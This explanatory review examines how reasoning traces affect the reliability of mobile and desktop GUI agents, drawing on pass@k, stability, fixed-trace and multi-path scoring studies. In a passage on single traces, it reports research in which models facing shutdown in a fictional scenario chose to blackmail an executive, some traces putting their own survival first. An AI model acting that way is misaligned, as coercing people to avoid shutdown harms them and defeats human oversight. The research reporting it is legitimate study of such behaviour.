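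For taps, Qu and colleagues used DBSCAN, a standard algorithm for finding dense patches of points. On a screen scaled to 1,000 by 1,000, it looks for taps that have enough other taps within 70 units and groups them with those neighbours. If two such taps lie within 70 units of each other, it merges their groups. Sixty taps along the search bar can therefore form a single decision even if the outermost ones are 300 units apart, as long as other taps fill the space between them. The remaining twelve taps, on the first hotel further down, form a separate decision. The result is four decisions with shares of 59%, 27%, 12% and 2%. Scrolling is correct, so stability is its share, 0.59. The effective number of decisions is about 2.7.

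The software uses a different rule for typed text. It merges two strings if they are nearly identical, or if one contains the other and they differ only moderately. In one example, it sorted 512 announcements of a science fair into six groups. In the three largest, the fair was in "our city next month" (225 samples), at Lincoln High School tomorrow (155) and on Sunday (114). The effective number of decisions is about 3.4, although every sample announced a science fair. High diversity can therefore reflect details that the task may have left open, as well as disagreement about what to do next.

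### Where reasoning helped and where it hurt

Qu and colleagues then compared each step's diversity and stability in the two modes. They counted diversity as changed if the effective number of decisions moved by more than 0.1, and stability as changed if it differed at all. The table shows how many steps fell into each combination when the agent went from direct to thinking mode.

| Model and change in diversity | Stability rose | Stability fell |
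|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B, diversity rose | 208 | 362 |
| GUI-Owl-7B, diversity fell | 75 | 54 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, diversity rose | 349 | 832 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, diversity fell | 81 | 72 |

The counts add up to 699 of the 3,438 steps for GUI-Owl-7B and 1,334 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The table omits the remaining steps, about four in five for GUI-Owl-7B, because diversity hardly changed or stability stayed exactly the same.

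Among the steps that do appear, reasoning spread the decisions more widely in 82% of cases for GUI-Owl-7B and 89% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. On those steps, stability fell about twice as often as it rose. On the few steps where reasoning narrowed the spread, stability rose slightly more often than it fell.

Stability rose mainly on steps where it had been low, which Qu and colleagues defined as direct mode getting the step right at most 40% of the time. It fell mainly on steps where it had been high, defined as more than 80% of the time. With one attempt per step, the losses outweighed the gains.

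The counts depend very little on how the software groups the taps. Qu and colleagues repeated the analysis with radii of 30, 90 and 140 units. The largest count, 832, stayed between 804 and 842, and GUI-Owl-7B's count, 362, stayed between 357 and 362. Adding up horizontal and vertical distance instead of measuring in a straight line changed no count by more than four.

### How much the pattern proves

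Those checks varied the grouping of taps but not the rule that any difference in stability counts as a change. Suppose an agent has the same 90% chance of success at a step in both modes. In two sets of 512 samples, the numbers of successes will match only about 4% of the time, so the step will nearly always register as a rise or a fall. The requirement that diversity also change removes many such steps from the table. In the middle of the range, the remaining errors should be about as likely to go up as down, so they can't easily explain 832 falls against 349 rises. However, the counts don't measure how large the changes were.

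A more serious problem is that stability can only range from 0 to 100%, so steps that direct mode always gets right can't improve and steps it never gets right can't get worse. One would therefore expect gains on unstable steps and losses on stable ones from almost any change that isn't closely tied to the original success rate.

In an extreme case, each mode might have a stability of 0.95 on 60% of the steps and 0.05 on the rest, with no relation between the two modes' good steps. Both modes would then have identical pass@k curves. But thinking mode would average 0.59 both on the steps where direct mode is good, a loss of 36 points, and on the steps where direct mode is bad, a gain of 54 points. Reasoning would therefore seem to hurt stable steps and help unstable ones, and switching it off would seem to do the same if the steps were grouped by their stability in thinking mode instead.

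A similar pattern appeared in semi-online evaluation, where Qu and colleagues gave the agents their own history but did not switch reasoning on or off. Stability rose mainly on steps where it had been low and fell slightly on steps where it had been high. For GUI-Owl-7B, stability rose by an average of 45 points on the steps that improved and fell by an average of 39 on those that got worse.

The link between diversity and stability is also partly arithmetic. An agent that already picks the correct decision 95% of the time can hardly spread its choices more widely without picking that decision less often. This may account for most of the 362 and 832 steps where diversity rose and stability fell, and those steps would look the same whether the reasoning was thoughtful or random.

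The steps where both measures rose are more informative. There were 208 of them for GUI-Owl-7B (6% of the sample) and 349 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B (10%), though some may have improved only slightly. On such a step, direct mode might press Enter every time, while thinking mode presses Enter 70% of the time and correctly scrolls the other 30%. The chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts would then rise from zero to 94%.

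The step-by-step comparison does show that the two modes succeed at partly different steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?* (2026), which compares six pairs of models, likewise reports that models with and without reasoning fail on different sets of tasks, so the benefits and harm of reasoning largely cancel out.

### The crossing between one attempt and eight

The pass@k curves are better evidence of a reversal, because they would not cross in the example with unrelated good steps. In Qu and colleagues' plot, thinking mode does worse than direct mode on one attempt, but it gains on direct mode as the number of attempts grows and is ahead by eight attempts. The plot shows only curves, without exact values, so the order is clearer than the size of the lead.

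Such a crossing means, by Yang's theorem, that the two distributions of success chances also cross. In practice, thinking mode has fewer steps with almost no chance of success, while direct mode has more steps where success is almost certain.

ByteDance researchers had seen the same reversal a year earlier. In *UI-TARS* (2025), they trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to act both with and without reasoning, and compared the two by changing only the prompt at test time. On AndroidControl, GUI-Odyssey and the web benchmark Mind2Web, the agent did slightly worse with reasoning when it had one sample per step, and clearly better when it had 16 or 64. They suggest that with one sample the agent can get stuck on a flawed line of reasoning, such as one about an object that isn't on the screen. With more samples, at least one is more likely to contain the correct action.

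That agent had trained on data from all three benchmarks. On AndroidWorld, for which it had no training data, reasoning did better even with one attempt. Another possible explanation for Qu and colleagues' results, then, is that direct mode does well on steps that resemble its training data, and reasoning disrupts learned behavior that already works. But AndroidWorld also differs from the three benchmarks in being a live test. And all six models in the benchmark comparison lost points on HyperTrack, which was presumably new to at least the Qwen and GUI-Owl models.

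Some of reasoning's lead at eight attempts may come from the sampling settings. UI-TARS-1.5-7B ran at a temperature of 0.1, where a token that would be twice as likely as its rival at a temperature of 1 becomes about a thousand (2^10) times as likely. In direct mode the agent writes only a short action, so it will often produce the same one in all eight attempts. A reasoning trace contains many more tokens, and an early choice between two almost equally likely tokens can change the rest of the trace. A higher temperature might give direct mode some of the same variety without any reasoning. Qu and colleagues kept the settings fixed, so their experiment can't show how much of the lead depends on the low temperature for this agent.

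Curves can also cross between two models that differ in much more than reasoning. GUI-Owl-7B averaged 65.49% on the offline benchmarks and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 54.98%. But with 512 samples per step, the Qwen model appears to have found the correct action at least once on 87.75% of the sampled steps, and GUI-Owl-7B on 82.02%.

### How fair the comparison was to each mode

The Qwen results are the hardest to attribute to reasoning because the Instruct and Thinking models had different training data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the Instruct models on ordinary answers and the Thinking models on worked-out reasoning. The Thinking models also learned from a separate set of difficult problems with long solutions, weighted towards science, mathematics and agent tasks. GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B avoid this problem because each is a single model run in two modes. Both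 show wider choices and more losses than gains with reasoning.

For the sampling study, Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with the Thinking model's settings, which raised its temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and allowed less likely tokens that its usual settings would have excluded. Both modes therefore used the same sampling settings, but direct mode did not run as its developers intended. The extra randomness probably made direct mode less reliable on one attempt and more varied over eight. If so, thinking mode would have trailed by more at one attempt and led by more at eight had the Instruct model used its own settings.

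The limit on response length may have put thinking mode at a disadvantage. Qu and colleagues capped every response in the sampling study at 2,048 tokens, while Qwen's developers recommend allowing 40,960 for visual tasks on the model card for the 4B thinking model. A trace that reaches the cap ends before the agent gives an action, so the attempt fails even if the reasoning was good. GUI-Owl-7B's traces on the hotel screen are only a few sentences long, so the cap is more likely to have affected Qwen.

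All three models in the sampling study have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2025. GUI-Owl's benchmark losses were no smaller at 32 billion parameters, which is some reason to think the pattern isn't confined to the smallest models. It provides little evidence about agents much larger than that, or agents with much more reinforcement learning on real tasks.

### Eight attempts at a step

In this experiment, an agent succeeds under pass@8 if any of its eight responses to the same static screen matches the recorded action, but an agent actually operating a phone has no recorded action to check its responses against.

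Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 87.75% of steps at least once in 512 samples, but it apparently solved every step at least once in only 33.65% of tasks. For GUI-Owl-7B, the figure was 23.63%. In most tasks, even someone who could pick out the correct action whenever the model sampled it would have been unable to follow the recorded path to the end.

Each attempt in thinking mode also uses more computation, because it includes a reasoning trace. Qu and colleagues matched only the number of attempts. With the computation that thinking mode used for eight attempts, direct mode could have made many more.

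An agent's stability may differ outside the recordings. Several of the same researchers later worked on an agent for real apps. Their *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (Cao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) argues that offline tests cannot faithfully measure how stably an agent acts in real use, where the state of the user's account, permission requests and payment checks keep changing what the agent has to deal with.

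## Experiments that hold the reasoning fixed and resample the action

In thinking mode, an agent samples a reasoning trace and then an action, and either step can make its decisions vary. Sampling both together doesn't show which step causes more of the variation. If an experimenter holds one trace fixed and resamples only the action, any remaining variation must come from sampling the action.

### Fixing one trace

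Qu and colleagues call this fixed-thought inference. They changed each model's chat template so that they could insert a finished trace where the model's own reasoning would normally go. On the hotel screen, the inserted trace might be the one about scrolling down to see more hotels. The model then generates only the action. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of decisions after that trace.

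The entropy of this distribution, averaged over traces, is H(A|Z), and the remaining diversity in ordinary thinking mode is I(A;Z). In the earlier example with two traces, fixing the trace would lower the effective number of decisions from 2 to about 1.4.

With the trace fixed, the phone agents' decisions were highly concentrated at most steps, with a few outliers. Most of the wide spread in ordinary thinking mode therefore seems to come from differences between traces. One randomly chosen trace per step is enough to show this, because chance differences average out over many steps, but not to describe any particular step. Qu and colleagues plot the distributions without giving averages, so their experiment doesn't show what percentage of the spread comes from the traces.

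The prompts and settings probably explain part of the result. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is prompted to end its reasoning with a one-sentence summary of the next action and its target, and one of GUI-Owl-7B's traces on the hotel screen ended with an instruction to press Enter. When the reasoning already states the action, resampling has little room to change it, especially at the temperature of 0.1 used for UI-TARS. Vaguer endings presumably allow more variation. Another GUI-Owl trace ended only with the intention to run the search, and the agent then tapped the search bar, although pressing Enter would have fitted the trace at least as well.

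### When the action departs from the trace

Because of the outliers, Qu and colleagues asked how often an agent's action fails to match its reasoning, and whether such mismatches are correlated with failure. They used three larger models (GUI-Owl-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and UI-Venus-Navi-72B) as judges to work out which action a reasoning trace implies. Each judge generated an action from the trace 32 times, and its most frequent action became its vote. They counted an attempt as a mismatch if the judges' consensus differed from the agent's action.

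On 648 cases that people had labelled, half of them mismatches, this procedure was right 89.8% of the time. Its errors were lopsided. It wrongly flagged 51 of the 324 cases where trace and action agreed, and missed only 15 of the 324 mismatches. Qu and colleagues then applied it to 10,000 attempts by GUI-Owl-7B:

| | Action correct | Action wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and action agree | 5,531 | 1,976 | 73.7% |
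| Trace and action disagree | 456 | 2,037 | 18.3% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that mismatches cause failures. A crowded screen could make an agent both more likely to stray from its reasoning and more likely to fail for other reasons. The judges may also have created part of the gap, because they are larger models and may pick the right action from a vague trace when the smaller agent picks a wrong one. The attempt would then count as a mismatch because the agent failed.

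The judges' error rates suggest that something like this happened. If those rates hold for the 10,000 attempts, only about 12% were real mismatches, not the 25% that the judges flagged, and more than half of the flagged attempts were false alarms. If the false alarms had succeeded as often as other attempts where trace and action agreed, the flagged group would have succeeded at least 41% of the time, but it succeeded only 18.3% of the time. So either the judges raised fewer false alarms here than on the labelled cases, or the false alarms were mostly failed attempts. A cleaner test would make the agent carry out the action that its trace implies and measure whether it succeeds more often.

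Even if the judges' verdicts are all correct, about half of the failures (1,976 of 4,013) came from actions that followed the trace. In those cases, the reasoning already contained the error, or at least the departure from the recorded path.

Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the mismatches by type. In 66, the agent performed the wrong kind of action, such as tapping when the trace called for a scroll. In 40, it performed the right kind of action on the wrong target, which they link to trouble locating things on the screen. In the other two, the action was invalid.

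### Tool calls that still vary

A similar experiment with a different kind of agent found more variation in the action after a fixed trace. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions about images and can use a Python interpreter, a web search and an image zoom. The agents are versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking further trained to use tools. Kang and colleagues took failed attempts, kept the reasoning up to the first tool call and sampled 16 continuations from there. Another model grouped the new tool calls by intent. The calls from each trace fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups on average, depending on the tool, and only about 30% of the traces led to a single group.

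This conflicts less with the phone results than it might seem. A count of groups ignores their sizes. If 14 of the 16 calls share one intent and the other two each have their own, there are three groups, but the effective number of decisions is only about 1.6. Traces that left the agent undecided may also be overrepresented in failed attempts. A tool call usually involves more choices than a tap, too. After a trace that ends with a plan to search the web, the agent still has to choose the query, and after one that ends with a plan to zoom in, it has to choose where.

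Kang and colleagues ran the experiment to improve reinforcement learning training. When every tool-using attempt at a question had failed, they kept the reasoning trace from one failed attempt and sampled four new continuations. At least one continuation succeeded in about 12% of these cases, so some failed attempts had contained usable reasoning. These successes can't be attributed to the new tool call alone, because each continuation also included the tool's output and any later reasoning.

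Sampling whole new attempts worked almost as well. Across four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with fixed traces averaged 53.9% pass@1 and 70.2% pass@4, compared with 52.1% and 69.1% when the extra training attempts started from scratch.

### Swapping the trace or the plan

An experimenter can also replace the reasoning with different reasoning and see whether the action follows the replacement. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory* with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B agents that move files, some of which are locked. Background events lock and unlock files during the task, but the agent isn't told which files are locked as a result, so it has to work that out from the history.

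In one experiment, an agent received reasoning that its model had written for a history in which one file's lock had the opposite setting. The agent acted on that reasoning rather than on its actual history. The models always chose the most likely token, so the experiment measures how strongly the reasoning affects the action, but it can't measure how much the action varies when the reasoning is fixed.

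In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) wrote plans for two commercial models, gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.4-mini, to follow. In each of 160 tasks, mostly in customer service, the agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first. The plans came in pairs that differed only in which piece had priority. Switching the priority changed the chance that the agent looked up a given piece first by 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

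Deleting the plan could have a much smaller effect than replacing it with the opposite one. In the retail tasks, gpt-5.6-luna looked up the first item 90.9% of the time with a plan that favored it, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the opposite plan. Comparing only the favorable plan with no plan would wrongly suggest that plans hardly matter, which is the trap in the paper's title. Comparing thinking mode with direct mode can mislead in the same way. Where direct mode already picks the action that most traces lead to, removing the trace changes little, even if a different trace would have changed the action.

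In a follow-up test of retail and airline tasks, a single sentence stating the priority, without the rest of the plan, had an effect of 87 to 100 points. This fits the suspicion that a phone agent's action depends heavily on any sentence in the trace that names that action.

The plans didn't make the agents fully repeatable. When Li and colleagues ran the same plan twice, the outcomes differed in 0 to 18% of cases. For comparison, an agent that chose one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time on every task would make different choices in 18% of paired runs. Li and colleagues measured repeatability only for runs with a plan, so it's unclear whether the plans made the agents more repeatable.

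Steering the first lookup also didn't clearly help the agents finish their tasks. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan were between 19.4 points lower and 8.3 points higher than without one, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was clearly more than noise. This isn't surprising, because the tasks allowed the lookups in either order.

### One trace as a sample of the reasoning

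Because traces strongly influence actions and differ from run to run, a single trace is a poor guide to how a model reaches its decisions. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues this by regenerating traces from many different points. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. On eight prompts chosen because the answers varied, it answered yes in 46% of runs on average, so an employer could learn very little about the model's next decision from one trace that ends in a rejection.

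Fixing a whole trace also can't show where in the trace the model made its decision. The chain rule for mutual information splits I(A;Z) into a sum with one term per sentence, measuring how much that sentence reveals about the action given everything before it. Macar and colleagues estimate a sentence's effect by comparing the model's decisions when it continues from just before the sentence and from just after it. In the interview experiment, 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the answer. A phone agent's trace that ends by naming the action may also have settled on that action earlier.

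A decision can also build up gradually. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of a trace written with the hint present, and had the model finish the trace 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence caused a jump in how often it did so.

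A striking sentence in a reasoning trace may affect the action less than it appears to, so someone reading a single trace could easily blame the wrong sentence. In a fictional scenario where a model faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive, some traces contained statements that the model's own survival came first. Removing these statements and resampling barely changed how often four models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

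Macar and colleagues also found that sentences inserted from elsewhere tended to affect decisions less than sentences the model itself had generated at that point. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten insertions left the nearby reasoning unchanged 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. Experiments that insert text from elsewhere may therefore underestimate how much reasoning affects decisions. Qu and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting traces from the agent's own thinking mode.

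For Qu and colleagues' phone agents, most of the variation in actions seems to come from the reasoning traces, while the tool-using agents also vary a good deal in the call they make after a given trace. None of these studies reports I(A;Z) as a share of total diversity, which would require sampling several traces at each step and several actions after each trace. The two experiments that fixed a trace and resampled the action used only open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on commercial models whose full reasoning is hidden.

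### Removing the randomness from whole runs

In a live run, the environment can vary as well. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

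To find out how much of this comes from sampling, the study ran three open models three times on each task. It first set the temperature to 0 with batch-invariant inference. In a further condition, it also had the model write a plan from the instruction and the opening screen, and reused that plan in every run. The table gives pass^1 (the same as pass@1) and pass^3.

| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 and a reused plan |
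|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Temperature 0 made OpenCUA and UI-TARS more reliable and Qwen less reliable. It roughly turns a 60% chance of the right decision into 100% and a 40% chance into 0%, so it helps a model whose most likely decision is usually right. This is an approximation because picking the most likely token each time doesn't always lead to the most likely decision.

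Reusing the plan returned Qwen to about its starting level, made little difference to OpenCUA, and removed most of UI-TARS's gain. An agent that reuses a plan also repeats any mistakes in it.

If the agent and the computer were deterministic, every task would succeed in all three runs or in none, and pass^1 would equal pass^3. At temperature 0 the two rates still differed by 8 to 13 points, and at 0.7 by 10 to 11 points. Much of the variation in these runs therefore didn't come from sampling traces or actions. Small differences in what the computer displays are a likely source. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which may be noise, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

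Unclear instructions were another source. An agent may interpret a vague request differently on each run, and the automatic check may accept only one interpretation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the check required. Separately, they let the agents retry the original tasks up to five times after a failure. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a simulated user explained what was wrong.

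| Model, pass^1 / pass^3 | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

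Clearer instructions raised pass^3 by 2.5 to 12.2 points for all three models. Setting the temperature to 0 had raised it by about 5 points for two models and lowered it by almost 6 for the third. Clearer instructions therefore seem more dependable than temperature 0, although the two tests used different models. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions did about as well as up to five retries without an explanation.

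Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started from the clearer instructions and also tried plans based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. Writing these plans required information about which earlier runs had succeeded, which the software got from the benchmark's own checks.

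## Whole tasks with reasoning switched on and off

An agent can match the recorded action less often and still finish more tasks, because it may take another route that works or correct its mistakes later. Testing whether reasoning helps it finish tasks therefore requires running it through whole tasks with reasoning on and off. Li Zhang, Longxi Gao and Mengwei Xu did this in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial models from early 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken.

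### Two models on AndroidWorld

In offline tests, reasoning made little difference to how accurately the models chose actions. On 500 AndroidControl examples with four prompts, it raised Claude's accuracy by 1.0 to 4.4 points and changed Gemini's by between −0.4 and +1.8. It did more harm on ScreenSpot, where the agent only has to give the position of a button or field. Gemini's accuracy fell by almost 30 points in two of the three answer formats. Claude's fell by 16 points in one format and rose by almost 9 in another.

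AndroidWorld has 116 live tasks, and its software checks whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the app's state. Zhang, Gao and Xu used three setups. In one, an agent design called M3A receives a screenshot with numbered marks on the buttons and fields. The other two use Android's text description of the screen, one with M3A and the other with a second design called T3A. In the table, "lost" is the share of tasks that only direct mode completed, and "won" is the share that only thinking mode completed.

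| Model and setup | Direct | Thinking | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, M3A with marks | 55.2% | 64.7% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude, M3A with text | 44.8% | 50.0% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Claude, T3A with text | 54.3% | 58.6% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini, M3A with marks | 35.3% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemini, M3A with text | 25.9% | 23.2% | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemini, T3A with text | 39.7% | 36.2% | 12.3% | 9.7% |

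Claude did better with reasoning in every setup and Gemini did worse. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it used a single model with thinking switched on or off, while Gemini's thinking mode was a separate experimental model. Claude improved on tasks rated easy or medium, but barely on hard ones.

Zhang, Gao and Xu conclude from the lost and won tasks that reasoning has real benefits and real costs, which partly cancel out. But they report no repeat runs in either mode, and an agent can also succeed once and fail once on the same task without a change of mode. If its chance of success is p, it succeeds on the first run and fails on the second with probability p(1 − p). Averaged over tasks, this probability equals pass^1 − pass^2.

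Anthropic's *The "think" tool*, a post from March 2025, reports how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet in direct mode succeeds on one attempt and on both of two attempts at the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. On the airline tasks, the rates are 33.2% and 20.6%. In two identical sets of runs, about 12.6% of the tasks would therefore succeed only in the first set, and about as many only in the second. On the retail tasks, the figure is 8.8% in each direction. Gemini's losses and gains on AndroidWorld are about this size, so they may be mostly sampling noise.

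Claude's result with the numbered screenshot is harder to attribute to chance. The percentages correspond to 12 tasks won and one lost. If reasoning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 300 comparisons. Even allowing for the six comparisons in the table, this is fairly good evidence that reasoning helped this agent on a single attempt.

### Valid actions marked as wrong

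Across the four AndroidControl prompts, Claude got 67 answers right in direct mode and wrong in thinking mode. Zhang, Gao and Xu went through them by hand to find out why:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid action that differed from the recorded one | 32 | 47.8% |
| Agent could see only one static screen | 10 | 14.9% |
| Unclear instruction | 8 | 11.9% |
| Agent misunderstood the screen | 7 | 10.5% |
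| Action didn't fit the reasoning | 6 | 8.9% |
| Other mistakes by the model | 4 | 6.0% |

So in almost half the cases, the agent had done nothing wrong. The ten cases in the second row have a related cause. After reasoning, the agent sometimes tried to go back and check that an earlier condition held. That can be sensible on a real phone, but offline scoring counts it as an error.

These findings don't show that fairer scoring would favour thinking mode. The audit covers only cases where thinking mode was marked wrong and direct mode right. In another 113 cases, thinking mode was marked right and direct mode wrong, and some of those direct-mode answers may also have been valid. If 47.8% of them were, correcting both groups would leave thinking mode with 35 losses and 59 wins, the same proportion as before. The audit could also have accepted too many thinking-mode answers, since a trace that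 explains an unusual action can make it look more reasonable.

Scoring against a single reference path can produce the whole reversal between one attempt and eight, even if both modes are equally good. Suppose either of two actions, A or B, would work at every step, and the reference path contains A at 70% of the steps. Direct mode always chooses A, while thinking mode chooses each action half the time.

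| | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded action counts, pass@1 | 70% | 50% |
| One recorded action counts, pass@8 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Both actions count, pass@1 | 100% | 100% |

When only one recorded action counts, thinking mode scores 20 points lower than non-thinking mode on one attempt but almost 30 points higher on eight. When both actions count, the two modes tie on one attempt.

Choosing more varied actions wouldn't by itself lower pass@1 here. If the recording contained A at only half the steps, both modes would score 50% on one attempt. Direct mode scores higher because its choices match the habits of the people who made the recordings. An agent could easily learn those habits by training on similar recordings, and reasoning might then lead it to other actions that work just as well.

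### Counting several actions as correct

Qu and colleagues compared each action with one recorded action, so their results are open to this objection. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) built *MobiBench*, an offline benchmark that accepts several actions at each step. They took recorded paths from existing datasets and had two language models propose other actions that would advance the task. Human annotators then added missing actions and removed bad ones, and three of them voted on each step. The benchmark covers 508 tasks in 66 apps, with an average of 2.95 valid actions per step.

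The agent gets credit for any action on the list. The evaluator then shows it the next screen of the recorded path, with a history written as if it had taken the recorded action. To complete a task, the agent must choose a valid action at every step.

Im and colleagues compared this method with others on the same AndroidWorld tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4.1:

| Evaluation method | Tasks completed |
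|---|---|
| Offline, one recorded action per step | 16.2% |
| Offline, several valid actions per step | 34.0% |
| Live, automatic check | 30.6% |
| Live, human judges | 32.3% |

Scoring against a single path roughly halved the agent's apparent success rate. Accepting several actions as correct brought the overall rate close to the human judges' figure, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks with the most crowded screens, the multi-path score was 47.9%, compared with 17.4% from the human judges. Im and colleagues report that their method has 94.72% fidelity to the human evaluation, but this figure appears to compare overall success rates rather than verdicts on individual tasks.

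They attribute the inflated score on crowded screens to the recorded paths, which tend to be short and direct. When an agent chooses a valid but roundabout action, the evaluator puts it back on the short path, so it skips the extra work. Multi-path scoring also gives no credit for recovering from a mistake, because one wrong action fails the whole task.

Even with several actions counted as correct, reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of the tasks when it output only an action and 40.9% when it wrote a thought first. Writing a thought first raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate from 24.6% to 32.7%. GPT-5.1 completed 40.6% with no reasoning, 39.2% with low reasoning effort, 42.1% with medium and 44.3% with high. With high effort, it completed about 19 more of the 508 tasks than with no reasoning, a difference that could be noise, and the time per task rose from 43 to 134 seconds.

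Im and colleagues give single-path scores only for each model's best configuration, not for each model with and without thoughts, so those results don't show how much the scoring method affects the comparison between modes. Under single-path scoring, GPT-4.1, which did best without thoughts, lost about 15 points, and GPT-4.1 mini, which did best with them, lost about 10. Single-path scoring can therefore penalise direct mode heavily too.

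When GPT-4.1 reviewed each proposed action before carrying it out, its success rate fell from 42.7% to 38.2%. The reviews corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 right ones. This resembles the phone agents' losses on steps that direct mode already handled well, but here the single recorded path can't explain the drop.

Researchers could test the objection directly by listing the valid actions at Qu and colleagues' 3,438 steps and rescoring the existing samples. If thinking mode's deficit on one attempt disappeared, the scoring would have caused it; if it remained, reasoning would be leading the agents to worse actions.

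Moving from single steps to whole tasks would be harder with those agents. On MobiBench, GUI-Owl-7B completed none of the tasks and UI-TARS-1.5-7B only 7.7%, mainly because they failed to open the right app or to declare the task finished. Leaving out those two kinds of step raised their scores to 36.2% and 32.1%. With those steps included, the agents might fail so often, with reasoning on or off, that comparing the two modes would show very little.

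### When offline and live scores disagree

Qu and colleagues list AndroidWorld scores for six models to test how well offline results predict live ones. Four of the six bear on the effect of reasoning:

| Model | Offline exact match | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 67.0% |

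The 4B thinking model trails the 8B direct-mode model by almost six points offline but leads by more than four in the live test. This may be because reasoning helps an agent recover from mistakes or find other routes, which offline scores don't measure. ByteDance's UI-TARS agent also did better with reasoning on AndroidWorld than its offline results would suggest.

However, the two Qwen models differ in training as well as in size, and no two models on the list differ only in mode. The lead of 4.4 points is about five tasks out of 116 and may be chance. An offline lead can also shrink for reasons unrelated to switching modes, as with the two GUI-Owl models, where the larger leads by more than five points offline but by less than one live.

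The 8B model still leads in semi-online evaluation, whichever of the paper's two scores for the 4B model is correct, so semi-online evaluation doesn't explain the change in ranking either.

### Thinking between tool calls

The best evidence that reasoning can make an agent more reliable comes from customer service. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool called "think" that only adds the model's text to the log. The agent could use it in the middle of a task, for example to check a refund request against the airline's rules after looking up the booking. Anthropic compared the tool with extended thinking, the model's built-in mode for reasoning before it starts a response.

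τ-bench scores the outcome of the whole conversation, so an agent loses nothing by taking an unusual route. Anthropic reports pass^k for one to five attempts. From those figures one can also calculate pass@5:

pass@5 = 5·pass^1 − 10·pass^2 + 10·pass^3 − 5·pass^4 + pass^5

| Configuration | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, direct mode | 33.2% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 60% |
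| Airline, extended thinking | 41.2% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 68% |
| Airline, think tool | 40.4% | 25.4% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 74% |
| Airline, think tool with prompt | 58.4% | 44.4% | 38.4% | 35.6% | 34.0% | 88% |
| Retail, direct mode | 78.3% | 69.5% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 58.3% | about 94% |
| Retail, extended thinking | 77.0% | 68.1% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 54.8% | about 91% |
| Retail, think tool | 81.2% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.6% | about 94% |

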